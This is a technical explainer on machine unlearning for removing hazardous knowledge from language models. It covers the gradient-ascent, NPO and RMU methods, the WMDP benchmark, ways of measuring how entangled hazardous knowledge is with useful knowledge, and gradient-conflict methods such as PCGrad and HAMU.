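# Measuring how entangled hazardous knowledge is with useful knowledge in trained models

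## Hazardous knowledge, unlearning and the terms needed to measure it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers first developed it for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data. More recently, they have tried to use it to remove dangerous knowledge from large language models. This is harder because dangerous and useful knowledge often come from the same fields and even the same papers. Several groups have therefore proposed ways to estimate how far a developer could separate the two in a given model, ideally before trying.

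A developer who trains a model on much of the virology literature may want it to help vaccine researchers without helping anyone make a virus more transmissible or more lethal. Anthropic's research post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the usual options. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests and can screen its inputs and outputs with classifiers, but both leave the knowledge in the model, where an attacker who gets past the safeguards can reach it. Data filtering avoids that problem by leaving hazardous texts out of the training data. However, it produces a single model with fixed abilities, so a developer who wants another version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory has to train a second model.

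Unlearning starts from the model the developer already has and needs far less computation than retraining, but it may also remove the vaccine knowledge. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method separates them cleanly. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) notes that entanglement also makes it difficult to predict how unlearning will affect a model's other knowledge. The developer still has to decide whether to try unlearning, and the measurements that might inform that decision use a few ideas from ordinary model training.

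### Losses, gradients and training steps

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss on a whole text $x$ is the average over its $T$ tokens:

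$$L(x, w) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. A model that has learned a field well tends to have a low loss on texts from that field, so researchers often use loss as a rough measure of knowledge.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Together the numbers form a vector, which has a length and a direction. The loss rises fastest in that direction.

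In one training step, the training program draws a small batch of texts, computes the loss and its gradient $g$, and moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, g$$

The number $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and is usually tiny. For a small enough step, the loss on that batch falls by about $\eta$ times the squared length of $g$. (Most real training uses an optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales the gradient before applying it, so this plain version is an approximation to what happens in practice.)

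A training step on one batch also changes the loss on every other text, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The size of this change depends on the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If $g_a$ is the gradient on vaccine texts and $g_b$ is the gradient on texts about enhancing a virus, a small training step on the vaccine texts with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the enhancement texts by about $-\eta\,(g_a \cdot g_b)$. When the dot product is positive, learning the vaccine texts also improves prediction of the enhancement texts.

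Suppose a model had only two weights, and $g_a = (3, 4)$. If $g_b = (4, 3)$, the dot product is $12 + 12 = 24$, so a small step on either batch lowers the loss on both. If $g_b = (-4, 3)$, the dot product is zero, and a small step on one batch barely changes the loss on the other. If $g_b = (-3, -4)$, it is $-25$, and a small step that lowers the loss on one batch raises it on the other.

The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

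$$\cos(g_a, g_b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The cosine runs from $-1$ for opposite directions to $1$ for identical ones. In the first example both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$. If $g_b$ is ten times longer, $(40, 30)$, the dot product rises to 240 but the cosine stays at 0.96. Ignoring length makes the cosine convenient for comparing pairs of texts whose gradients differ greatly in size, but a developer needs the size to know how far a loss will move.

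### Forget set, retain set and adjacent knowledge

*Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) gives the definition of unlearning from privacy research. A user selects part of the training data, the forget set, and asks for its removal. The rest is the retained data. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same probability distribution over weights as training on the retained data alone.

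That definition works better for a person's medical records than for virology. Nobody can list every text that taught a model something about enhancing pathogens, and the developer wants to remove a body of knowledge, however many documents it came from. In safety work, the forget set is therefore a sample of texts or questions that represent the knowledge the developer wants to remove. The retain set similarly represents the knowledge the developer wants to keep.

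Adjacent knowledge is the benign knowledge closest to hazardous knowledge, such as general virology for a vaccine developer or defensive security for a developer worried about hacking. It needs its own name because a retain set may contain hardly any of it. Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects, is a common retain set, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs it with hazardous forget texts. Comparing papers on pathogen enhancement with general encyclopedia articles may show little entanglement, but it gives a vaccine developer almost no information about how entangled the hazardous knowledge is with vaccine research.

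For this reason some researchers test unlearned models on material at several distances from the target. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trains models on facts about 200 invented authors, tries to make them forget some of those authors, and then tests them on the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) uses a similar scheme with Wikipedia passages, testing models on the forget set itself, other passages on the same topic, and passages on different topics. In the virology case, these three groups might be papers on enhancing transmissibility, papers on vaccine design, and articles about medieval history.

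### How the standard methods work

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, is an ordinary training step on the forget set with the sign reversed, $w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, g_f$, where $g_f$ is the gradient of the loss on that set. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied it to text that a model had memorized. Each step makes the forget texts less probable. The loss has no upper limit, since a probability can always get closer to zero, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show with a simple classifier that the gradient for an example stays about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting it correctly, so the weights keep changing.

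Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set. Maini and colleagues, who credit the method to Liu and colleagues, write the quantity to minimize as the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set. Writing $g_r$ for the gradient on the retain set, a single step becomes:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, g_f - \eta\, g_r$$

The first term undoes learning on the forget set and the second repeats learning on the retain set. If the two gradients were identical, the terms would cancel and the step would do nothing. In practice, developers give each term its own coefficient, and these coefficients determine how much benign performance they risk for a given amount of forgetting. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats retention as the main task and forgetting as a secondary task that should proceed only where it does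 no harm.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, deals with the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a technique that trains models on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half and treats every forget text as a rejected response. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_w}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

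where $p_w$ is the probability that the current model gives to the forget text, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave it, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient with each example multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,p_w^{\beta}}{p_w^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

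At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W = 1$, so the first NPO step matches a gradient-ascent step. As the model forgets a text, $W$ shrinks and reduces that text's contribution to the update. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ has dropped to 0.2 once the text's probability has fallen to a ninth of its original value. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this reduction disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Researchers often add a retain term to NPO, as in gradient difference.

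RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, uses an objective based on the model's internal activations rather than its output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer of the network and draw a random direction $u$ that stays fixed throughout. For each token of hazardous text, the forget loss is the squared distance between the activations at that layer and a scaled-up copy of $u$. Minimizing it pushes the activations toward a large, meaningless vector that later layers have trouble using. For each token of benign text, the retain loss is the squared distance between the new activations and those of the original model. RMU minimizes the forget loss plus a constant times the retain loss, and it changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. The value of unlearning partly depends on whether such a model has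 lost the knowledge or only the ability to express it.

### WMDP, the usual stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Both unlearning and its measurement require a test of what hazardous knowledge a model has. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing scores about 25%.

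| Field | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (233), dual-use virology (228), viral vectors (228), wider access to pathogens (135); reverse genetics and past bioweapons (449 together) |
| Chemistry | 408 | General knowledge (127), synthesis (78), deployment (65), and smaller topics such as procurement and purification (138) |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits (1,242), exploitation (272), background (271), actions after a break-in (182), reconnaissance (20) |

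Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They first worked out how an attacker might get from the idea for a pathogen to its release, or from scouting a computer network to controlling it, and then what the attacker would need to know along the way. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

WMDP is called a proxy because it avoids testing the most dangerous knowledge directly, since a public test of that knowledge would help attackers. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into levels. The lowest is general biology, which is worth keeping, and the highest is recipes for weapons, which the benchmark leaves out. WMDP covers the level between, which includes expert virology and techniques for analysing software. Its questions concern knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues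 hope that a model without the middle level will also lack most of the top level. They dropped questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. They also caution that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The questions may not measure hazardous skill well, particularly in cybersecurity.

WMDP's proxy questions fall on the boundary between hazardous knowledge and the knowledge a vaccine developer needs. Some cover viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells, even though gene therapy depends on them. Li and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity because they were unsure that removing the chemistry knowledge would justify the loss of general ability.

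WMDP also comes with texts to use as forget sets, since Li and colleagues wanted methods that work without seeing the test questions. The biology texts are the research papers on which the questions were based. The cybersecurity texts are passages from the code-hosting site GitHub that a language model rated 9 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, for offensive technical detail. To test benign knowledge, researchers commonly use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Its sections on virology and computer security test knowledge adjacent to the hazardous material, while college biology and college computer science are a little less closely related to it.

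### The case for measuring first

The vaccine developer would learn little from running one of these methods once, because the result depends on the method, the learning rate, the balance between forgetting and retaining, and above all the forget set. One forget set might contain only papers on making viruses more transmissible. Another might add papers on reverse genetics, the techniques for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, which would remove more of what an attacker needs but put vaccine work at greater risk. The developer would have to run and test each combination separately. Su and colleagues say they predict the damage in advance because discovering it only after unlearning is wasteful when a developer has several forget sets to compare.

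An estimate could also influence how a developer trains its next model. If measurements on a current model suggested that unlearning would badly damage vaccine knowledge, the developer would have a reason to consider filtering the next model's training data or using the approach in Anthropic's post, which builds removable compartments for dual-use knowledge into the model as it trains. Developers have to choose either method before training starts, and filtering can lose useful knowledge as well.

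Su and colleagues present their prediction as an early check, to be followed by the usual tests after unlearning. To be useful even for this, an estimate has to take much less compute than the unlearning runs it screens and rank them roughly by how much damage they would do.

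## What it means for two bodies of knowledge to be entangled

An estimate made before unlearning has to rest on something measurable, but researchers use "entanglement" to mean different things. Some mean that the hazardous and useful texts are similar, and others mean that the texts produce similar activations or similar gradients in the model. Still others mean that a dangerous skill is a combination of harmless ones, which is true of people as well as language models. These four conditions often occur together, but none of them guarantees the others.

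### Four meanings of the word

Two sets of texts resemble each other when they use similar words or treat similar subjects. Researchers usually measure this by taking the cosine between the texts' embeddings, which are vectors computed by a separate, smaller model. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) embedded all of English Wikipedia to find the neighbours of topics in WMDP's biology questions. The nearest neighbour of Agent Orange, the herbicide, was an album of the same name, and blood oranges came sixth. Knowing the herbicide's chemistry does not help anyone name the songs on the album. Similarly, Maini and colleagues generated the biographies of TOFU's invented authors from one template, which covers birthplace, birth year, genre, awards and parents' occupations. The biographies therefore read alike, but knowing one author's birthplace does not help anyone infer another's.

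A model's representations of two subjects overlap when it produces similar activations for both. *FALCON* (2025) measures this as the mutual information between activations on the forget set and the retain set, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and unlearns at the layer where it is lowest. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats the concept to be forgotten as a subspace, a set of directions in activation space. Representations can overlap even when the texts share no wording. For example, a multilingual model might produce similar activations for an English paper on influenza and a Chinese paper on measles.

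Two subjects share parameters when the same weights help to predict both, so that their gradients interact. Even very different texts can share parameters. Su and colleagues sorted Wikipedia passages into ten well-separated clusters and applied gradient ascent to passages from one cluster at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose on average 5.2-fold for those passages, 3.8-fold for other passages in the same cluster, and 2.4-fold for passages in other clusters. Presumably the other clusters were affected because articles on any subject share grammar and common words, which some of the same weights handle.

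In a very simple model, there is an exact relation between overlapping representations and interacting gradients. Suppose the model represents each example as a vector $x$ and predicts a number $y$ by taking the dot product $w \cdot x$. With squared error, the gradient on one example is $2(w \cdot x - y)\,x$. If $e$ stands for the prediction error $w \cdot x - y$, the gradients on a retained example $q$ and a forgotten example $f$ have the dot product

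$$g_q \cdot g_f = 4\, e_q\, e_f\, (x_q \cdot x_f)$$

The gradients do not interact if the two representations are at right angles or if the model already predicts $q$ perfectly. The second condition does not last, because the first unlearning step on $f$ shifts the prediction for $q$ and gives it an error. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyzed this effect for linear regression. After several steps of gradient ascent on $f$, the expected squared error on $q$ exceeds that of a model retrained without $f$ by an amount proportional to $(x_q \cdot x_f)^2$, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Ignoring that term, if all the vectors have length 1, the excess error is nine times as large for a retained example with a cosine of 0.9 to the forgotten one as for an example with a cosine of 0.3. Language models are not linear, so this is at best a rough guide to how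 they behave.

In the remaining sense, two bodies of knowledge are entangled when a skill in one depends on understanding the other. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reconstructs security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. They distinguish knowledge, such as a fact, from capabilities, which emerge when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. A beginner's lesson on how programs store data in memory reads nothing like a description of an exploit, and a model may represent the two quite differently, but someone who does not understand the lesson cannot devise the exploit. This dependence is one-way, because most programmers never need to write an exploit. A developer might therefore remove exploit writing with little harm to ordinary programming, then find that the model can work it out again from the knowledge it kept.

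### Unavoidable and incidental dependence

Rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence requires knowing how cells copy genetic material. This dependence is unavoidable because no change to the training data would remove it. Other dependence is incidental and comes from how topics happen to appear in the training data. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of two researchers whose names often appear together although their work is unrelated. A gradient-based method that suppresses knowledge of one may also suppress knowledge of the other.

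Different training data or a better unlearning method might remove incidental dependence. Where the dependence is unavoidable, the developer has to either give up some benign knowledge or accept that the model may rebuild the dangerous skill. This is why Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can fully control dual-use capabilities.

One way to identify avoidable damage is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. Dolgova and Stich did this with a classifier of handwritten digits, from which they removed the digit 9. The closer another digit was to 9 in the classifier's representations, the further the unlearned model's accuracy on it fell below the retrained model's. The retrained model recognized those digits without ever having seen a 9, so forgetting 9 did not require the loss.

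Retraining a large language model for this purpose costs too much, although a developer could try it on a small one. The comparison also depends on the training data. If papers on enhancing viruses contained the data's only clear account of a standard laboratory technique, a model retrained without them would not learn the technique either. That loss would look unavoidable, even though adding a textbook to the data could have prevented it.

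### Where knowledge sits in the weights

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, distinguish entanglement, which is how much structure two bodies of knowledge share, from localization, which is where in the weights a model stores a piece of knowledge. If a model stored facts about enhancing viruses in a single layer that also handles most of its vaccine knowledge, those facts would be well localized but badly entangled. A model could also scatter them across every layer in weights that nothing else uses, so they would not be entangled.

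Many unlearning methods first locate the knowledge to be removed and then update only the weights that seem to hold it. This is meant to leave everything else intact. To test whether it does, researchers have built models in which they know where the knowledge is.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, studied value vectors, parts of a model's feed-forward layers where earlier research suggests it stores facts. They trained a model on TOFU's retain set, picked 10% of its value vectors at random, then trained it on the forget set while updating only those vectors, so anything the model learned from the forget set had to be stored there. They then unlearned the forget set in two ways, updating either the vectors that held the knowledge or a different random 10%. With two models, four unlearning methods and two ways of scoring the balance between forgetting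 and retention, they found no significant difference (every p-value was above 0.3). They also tried training the model directly to reproduce the layer outputs of the version that had never seen the forget set, and updating the other random vectors worked about as well as updating the ones that held the knowledge.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, got a better result from localization, but only when they located facts by a method they call fact lookup. This method identifies the layers where information about the subject first enters the activations, for example where a simple classifier can begin to read off an athlete's sport. Output tracing instead identifies the components that most affect the model's final answer. Guo and colleagues changed the sport that three models associated with 16 or 64 athletes, updating only the components identified by each technique.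 They then retrained the models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts after output tracing, but about 20% after fact lookup. Output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. When they changed the sport of every athlete in a given sport, most of the techniques performed about equally.

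In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented personal profiles with details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups and let each group update only its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen individually at random. Profiles in different groups looked alike but were therefore stored in separate weights throughout the network. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set.

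Boglioni and colleagues measured precision by scoring how strongly unlearning had changed each weight, then calculating the probability that a weight assigned to the forget groups scored higher than one outside them. A precision of 0.5 is chance. In the smaller model, with email addresses, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) had a precision of 0.515, compared with 0.915 for an "oracle" that could update only the correct weights. SimNPO forgot nearly as much as the oracle, but it harmed general ability more, and more of the forgotten email addresses came back when the researchers trained the models on other profiles. The two methods resisted this attack equally well for phone and driver's license numbers. The oracle also used gradient difference rather than SimNPO's objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of which weights were updated.

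In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) put invented facts either into a model's original weights or into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Their technique for locating facts was very accurate, scoring 0.981 on the same kind of scale that Boglioni and colleagues used. However, unlearning a fact where it was stored worked better than unlearning it in the other location for only 17 of 36 targets. Updating the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36, almost regardless of where the fact was stored.

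Lee and colleagues provide the cleanest test of whether location affects how much benign knowledge a model loses when it is made to forget something, because they changed only the region they targeted. They found no effect. In the other experiments, the benefits appeared mainly when someone tried to restore the forgotten knowledge. Location may therefore matter more for whether forgetting lasts than for how much benign knowledge is lost. If so, a developer could know exactly where a model keeps its knowledge of enhancing viruses and still have little idea how removing it would affect the model's knowledge of vaccine research.

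### Retain cost at a fixed amount of forgetting

A more direct definition starts from the damage itself. Suppose a developer runs one unlearning method on one model at many settings $s$, such as different learning rates. For each run, let $\Delta L_f(s)$ be the rise in loss on test texts from the forget set's subject and $\Delta L_r(s)$ the rise on test texts for the knowledge to be kept. The retain cost at a forgetting level $\varphi$ is the smallest damage among the runs that forget at least that much:

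$$C(\varphi) = \min_{s}\ \{\Delta L_r(s) : \Delta L_f(s) \geq \varphi\}$$

Plotting $C$ against $\varphi$ gives the trade-off curve. Wybitul and colleagues build these curves from four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and compare them at $\varphi = 0.4$. A rise of 0.4 in the loss multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 0.67. The researchers stop a run soon after its loss on the forget texts passes that of a model trained without such texts, because they consider any further rise damage to the model rather than removal of knowledge.

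The level of forgetting has to be the same in any comparison because a method that forgets almost nothing will also damage almost nothing. Lee and colleagues approach the same problem from the other side, comparing how much different methods have forgotten when general performance has dropped to 95% of its original value. They also compute the area under the whole curve, and the two scores can disagree. Of three existing localization methods that they tested on Llama-3.1-8B, the one with the smallest area forgot the most at the 95% mark. (Updating randomly chosen vectors beat all three on both scores.)

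Su and colleagues instead divide the rise in log perplexity on the evaluation texts by the rise on the forget texts, which is $\Delta L_r / \Delta L_f$ in the notation above. A ratio of zero means no collateral damage, and a ratio of 1 means that log perplexity rose as much on the evaluation texts as on the forget texts. A single number is convenient, but it describes one point on the curve and may change if the developer pushes the forgetting further. It takes a retraining test like the one Guo and colleagues ran to show whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely suppressed it, because neither the ratio nor the retain cost distinguishes the two.

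### Why separability depends on the model, the method and the texts

Suppose a developer wants to know which is harder to separate from its benign neighbours, viral enhancement or exploit writing. The retain sets are general virology for the former and defensive security for the latter. The developer tries gradient difference at three settings and RMU at one, with these invented results:

| Method and setting | Rise in forget loss, both topics | Rise in virology loss after unlearning viral enhancement | Rise in defensive security loss after unlearning exploit writing |
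|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, low learning rate | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Gradient difference, medium learning rate | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference, high learning rate | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

At a forgetting level of 0.4, the best gradient-difference runs lose 0.06 in useful knowledge when removing viral enhancement and 0.03 when removing exploit writing, so viral enhancement looks twice as hard to separate. With RMU it looks half as hard, with losses of 0.01 and 0.02. The order also reverses with gradient difference at a forgetting level of 0.8.

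Such a reversal could easily happen, because the two methods are sensitive to different kinds of overlap. Gradient difference can change any weight, so the damage it does to useful knowledge depends heavily on how the gradients interact. RMU works on the activations at one layer, so it does most damage when hazardous and benign texts produce similar activations there. Attack code and defensive code might have nearly identical activations at that layer even if their gradients interact less than those of the two virology topics. A developer free to use either method would choose RMU for both topics, and an untried method might do even less damage.

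There is some evidence that real models show this dependence on the method. Qian and colleagues selected the most promising weights to update for NPO and then for SimNPO, a closely related method, and the two selections shared only about a quarter of their weights. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that correlations between entanglement and what a model still reveals after unlearning reversed sign when the unlearning method changed.

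How entangled two bodies of knowledge are also depends on the model. Wybitul and colleagues varied only how separately their models represented biology and other subjects, and the retain cost differed about fourfold under two of three methods. Rinberg and colleagues, however, found nearly identical patterns of damage in four families of ordinary models and concluded that the damage depends on the method rather than the model. Both findings could be right if models trained in the usual way on similar texts end up about equally entangled.

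The choice of texts affects both sides of the measurement. Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics, so the same model can appear to have forgotten a lot or a little depending on the questions used. On the retain side, Boglioni and colleagues noticed in early experiments that some methods unlearned poorly when the forget and retain sets asked for the same kind of personal detail, such as an email address, even though the models had learned the two sets in separate weights. In their main experiments, they therefore always used different kinds of detail for the two sets.

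## Gradient conflict and the cost of forgetting

Drawing a trade-off curve takes many unlearning runs. Two gradients, one on the forget set and one on the retain set, take much less compute and are enough to estimate how a single small step will change both losses. The idea comes from research on training one model for several tasks at once.

### Conflict between tasks learned together

A model that learns several tasks together sometimes does worse than separate models trained on one task each. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) attribute part of this to conflicting gradients, which they define as gradients with negative cosine similarity. When two tasks' gradients conflict, a small gradient step on one task raises the other's loss. In their account, conflict does harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves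 sharply. Conflict alone is not enough, because a small step along the average gradient still lowers the average loss.

Their remedy, PCGrad (short for projecting conflicting gradients), removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If $g_a \cdot g_b$ is negative, PCGrad replaces $g_a$ with

$$g_a - \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_b\|^2}\, g_b$$

which is at right angles to $g_b$. It changes $g_b$ in the same way and then adds the two results. If the dot product is zero or positive, it leaves both gradients alone.

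Suppose task a has the gradient $(3, 4)$ and task b has the gradient $(0, -1)$, so their cosine is $-0.8$. An ordinary descent step uses the sum, $(3, 3)$. With learning rate $\eta$, it lowers the loss on task a by about $21\eta$ but raises the loss on task b by about $3\eta$, because a's gradient is five times as long. PCGrad changes the gradients to $(3, 0)$ and $(0.48, -0.36)$. A step using their sum lowers the loss on a by only about $9\eta$, but it also lowers the loss on b, by about $0.36\eta$.

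For two tasks with convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad ends either at the lowest combined loss or at a point where the cosine between the two gradients is exactly $-1$. There, the projection reduces both gradients to zero, so training stops. They expected the noise in small batches to prevent this in practice.

Later work cast some doubt on how much conflict matters. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad depends on taking the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained image models of many sizes on pairs of tasks or image collections. Larger models tended to gain more from joint training, yet the amount of gradient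 conflict hardly changed with size, so something else must explain the larger gain.

### Why the sign reverses in unlearning

Unlearning reverses the test for gradient conflict used in multitask learning, because the forget loss should rise while the retain loss stays low, whereas in multitask learning both losses should fall. A gradient-ascent step on the forget loss adds $\eta\, g_f$ to the weights, which changes the retain loss by about $\eta\,(g_f \cdot g_r)$, so the retain loss rises when the dot product is positive.

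In the earlier two-weight example, with gradients of $(3, 4)$ on vaccine texts and $(4, 3)$ on texts about enhancing a virus, training on either set helped with the other. This is a problem for a developer trying to unlearn viral enhancement, because each ascent step on the enhancement loss raises the vaccine loss by about $24\eta$. If the enhancement gradient were $(-3, -4)$, an ascent step would lower the vaccine loss by $25\eta$. Gradient conflict still means a small weight change that helps one objective harms the other, but in unlearning it happens when the gradients of the two losses are aligned.

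Papers differ in the sign they give the forget gradient. Xiao and colleagues use $-g_f$, the gradient of the negated forget loss, so that training minimizes both this loss and the retain loss, and conflict again means a negative dot product. A cosine of $-0.3$ between "forget" and "retain" gradients can therefore indicate conflict in one paper and no conflict in another.

With the sign changed, PCGrad can be applied to unlearning. Xiao and colleagues use a one-sided version, applied separately to each module of the network. They remove the part of the forgetting step that would raise the retain loss but leave the retain gradient untouched, because they treat retention as the main task. In a test with WMDP's biology questions, combining SimNPO with ordinary training on the retain set reduced the model's MMLU score from 59.8% to 26.7%, close to guessing. With the projection added, the score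 was 56.4%. WMDP accuracy was 26.1% without the projection and 28.7% with it, so the model forgot slightly less but kept most of its general ability.

PCGrad's convergence proof does not apply here, because gradient ascent on a convex loss amounts to minimizing a concave one. PCGrad can also stop before reaching an optimum if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a case that Yu and colleagues considered unlikely but that becomes important here. If the forget and retain texts were identical, $-g_f$ and $g_r$ would be exactly opposed, and PCGrad would stop at the first step.

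### The cheapest step that forgets enough

Projection protects the retain loss but gives the developer no control over how much the model forgets. When $g_f$ and $g_r$ are nearly parallel, hardly any of the forgetting step survives. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, instead decide in advance how much each step must forget and look for the cheapest step that does so. Their method is called HAMU, for hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning. At each step it solves this problem for the weight change $\Delta w$:

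$$\text{minimize } g_r \cdot \Delta w \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_f \cdot \Delta w \geq Q \ \text{ and } \ \|\Delta w\| \leq R$$

The quantity $g_r \cdot \Delta w$ is the approximate change in the retain loss, and $g_f \cdot \Delta w$ is the approximate change in the forget loss. The developer chooses $Q$, the smallest acceptable rise in the forget loss. The radius $R$ keeps the step short enough for these approximations to hold. A solution exists only if $Q \leq R\,\|g_f\|$, since the largest possible rise in the forget loss, from a step of length $R$ along the forget gradient, is $R\,\|g_f\|$.

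To see what the best step looks like, split the weight change into a part along $g_f$ and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along $g_f$ affects the forget loss, and it needs a length of $Q/\|g_f\|$ to meet the requirement. By Pythagoras's theorem, this leaves a length of $\sqrt{R^2 - Q^2/\|g_f\|^2}$ for the other part, which the developer can use to reduce the retain loss without undoing the forgetting. The most useful direction for it is opposite to $g_{r\perp}$, the component of the retain gradient at right angles to the forget gradient:

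$$g_{r\perp} = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\, g_f$$

Chen and colleagues write $\kappa$ for the dot product $g_r \cdot g_f$ and call it the hardness of unlearning. The lowest possible change in the retain loss is then

$$F^* = \frac{\kappa\, Q}{\|g_f\|^2} - \|g_{r\perp}\|\sqrt{R^2 - \frac{Q^2}{\|g_f\|^2}}$$

The first term is the change in retain loss caused by the required forgetting, and the second is how much the rest of the step can reduce that loss.

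This formula applies when $\kappa$ is above the threshold $\kappa_1 = -Q\,\|g_r\|/R$. When $\kappa$ is at or below $\kappa_1$, an ordinary training step of length $R$ on the retain set already raises the forget loss by at least $Q$. HAMU takes that step, and the retain loss falls by $R\,\|g_r\|$, the most possible for a step of that length.

A higher threshold marks the point at which the best available step stops helping the retain set:

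$$\kappa_2 = \|g_r\|\,\sqrt{\|g_f\|^2 - (Q/R)^2}$$

Above $\kappa_2$, every step that satisfies both constraints raises the retain loss. Chen and colleagues call this unavoidable local collateral forgetting, and HAMU's stopping rule ends the run there.

Suppose both gradients have length 1, $R = 0.1$ and $Q = 0.05$. Then $\kappa_1 = -0.5$ and $\kappa_2 = \sqrt{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.87$. If $\kappa = 0.1$, the forgetting itself adds $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$ to the retain loss. The orthogonal component has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.01} \approx 0.995$ and the remaining part of the step has length $\sqrt{0.01 - 0.0025} \approx 0.087$. The remaining part lowers the retain loss by the product of these lengths, about 0.086. Overall, the retain loss falls by about 0.081. The table gives the result for other values.

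| Hardness $\kappa$ | Angle between the gradients | Lowest possible change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 120° | −0.100 |
| 0 | 90° | −0.087 |
| 0.1 | 84° | −0.081 |
| 0.5 | 60° | −0.050 |
| 0.87 | 30° | 0 |
| 0.9 | 26° | +0.007 |
| 1 | 0° | +0.050 |

Because part of each step is ordinary training on the retain set, the retain loss can fall even when forgetting leaves it higher than it would otherwise be. Without the forgetting requirement, the retain loss could have fallen by 0.1. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the developer gives up 0.019 of that improvement. Even with $\kappa = 0$, where the gradients do not interact, the developer gives up 0.013 because forgetting uses some of the permitted distance.

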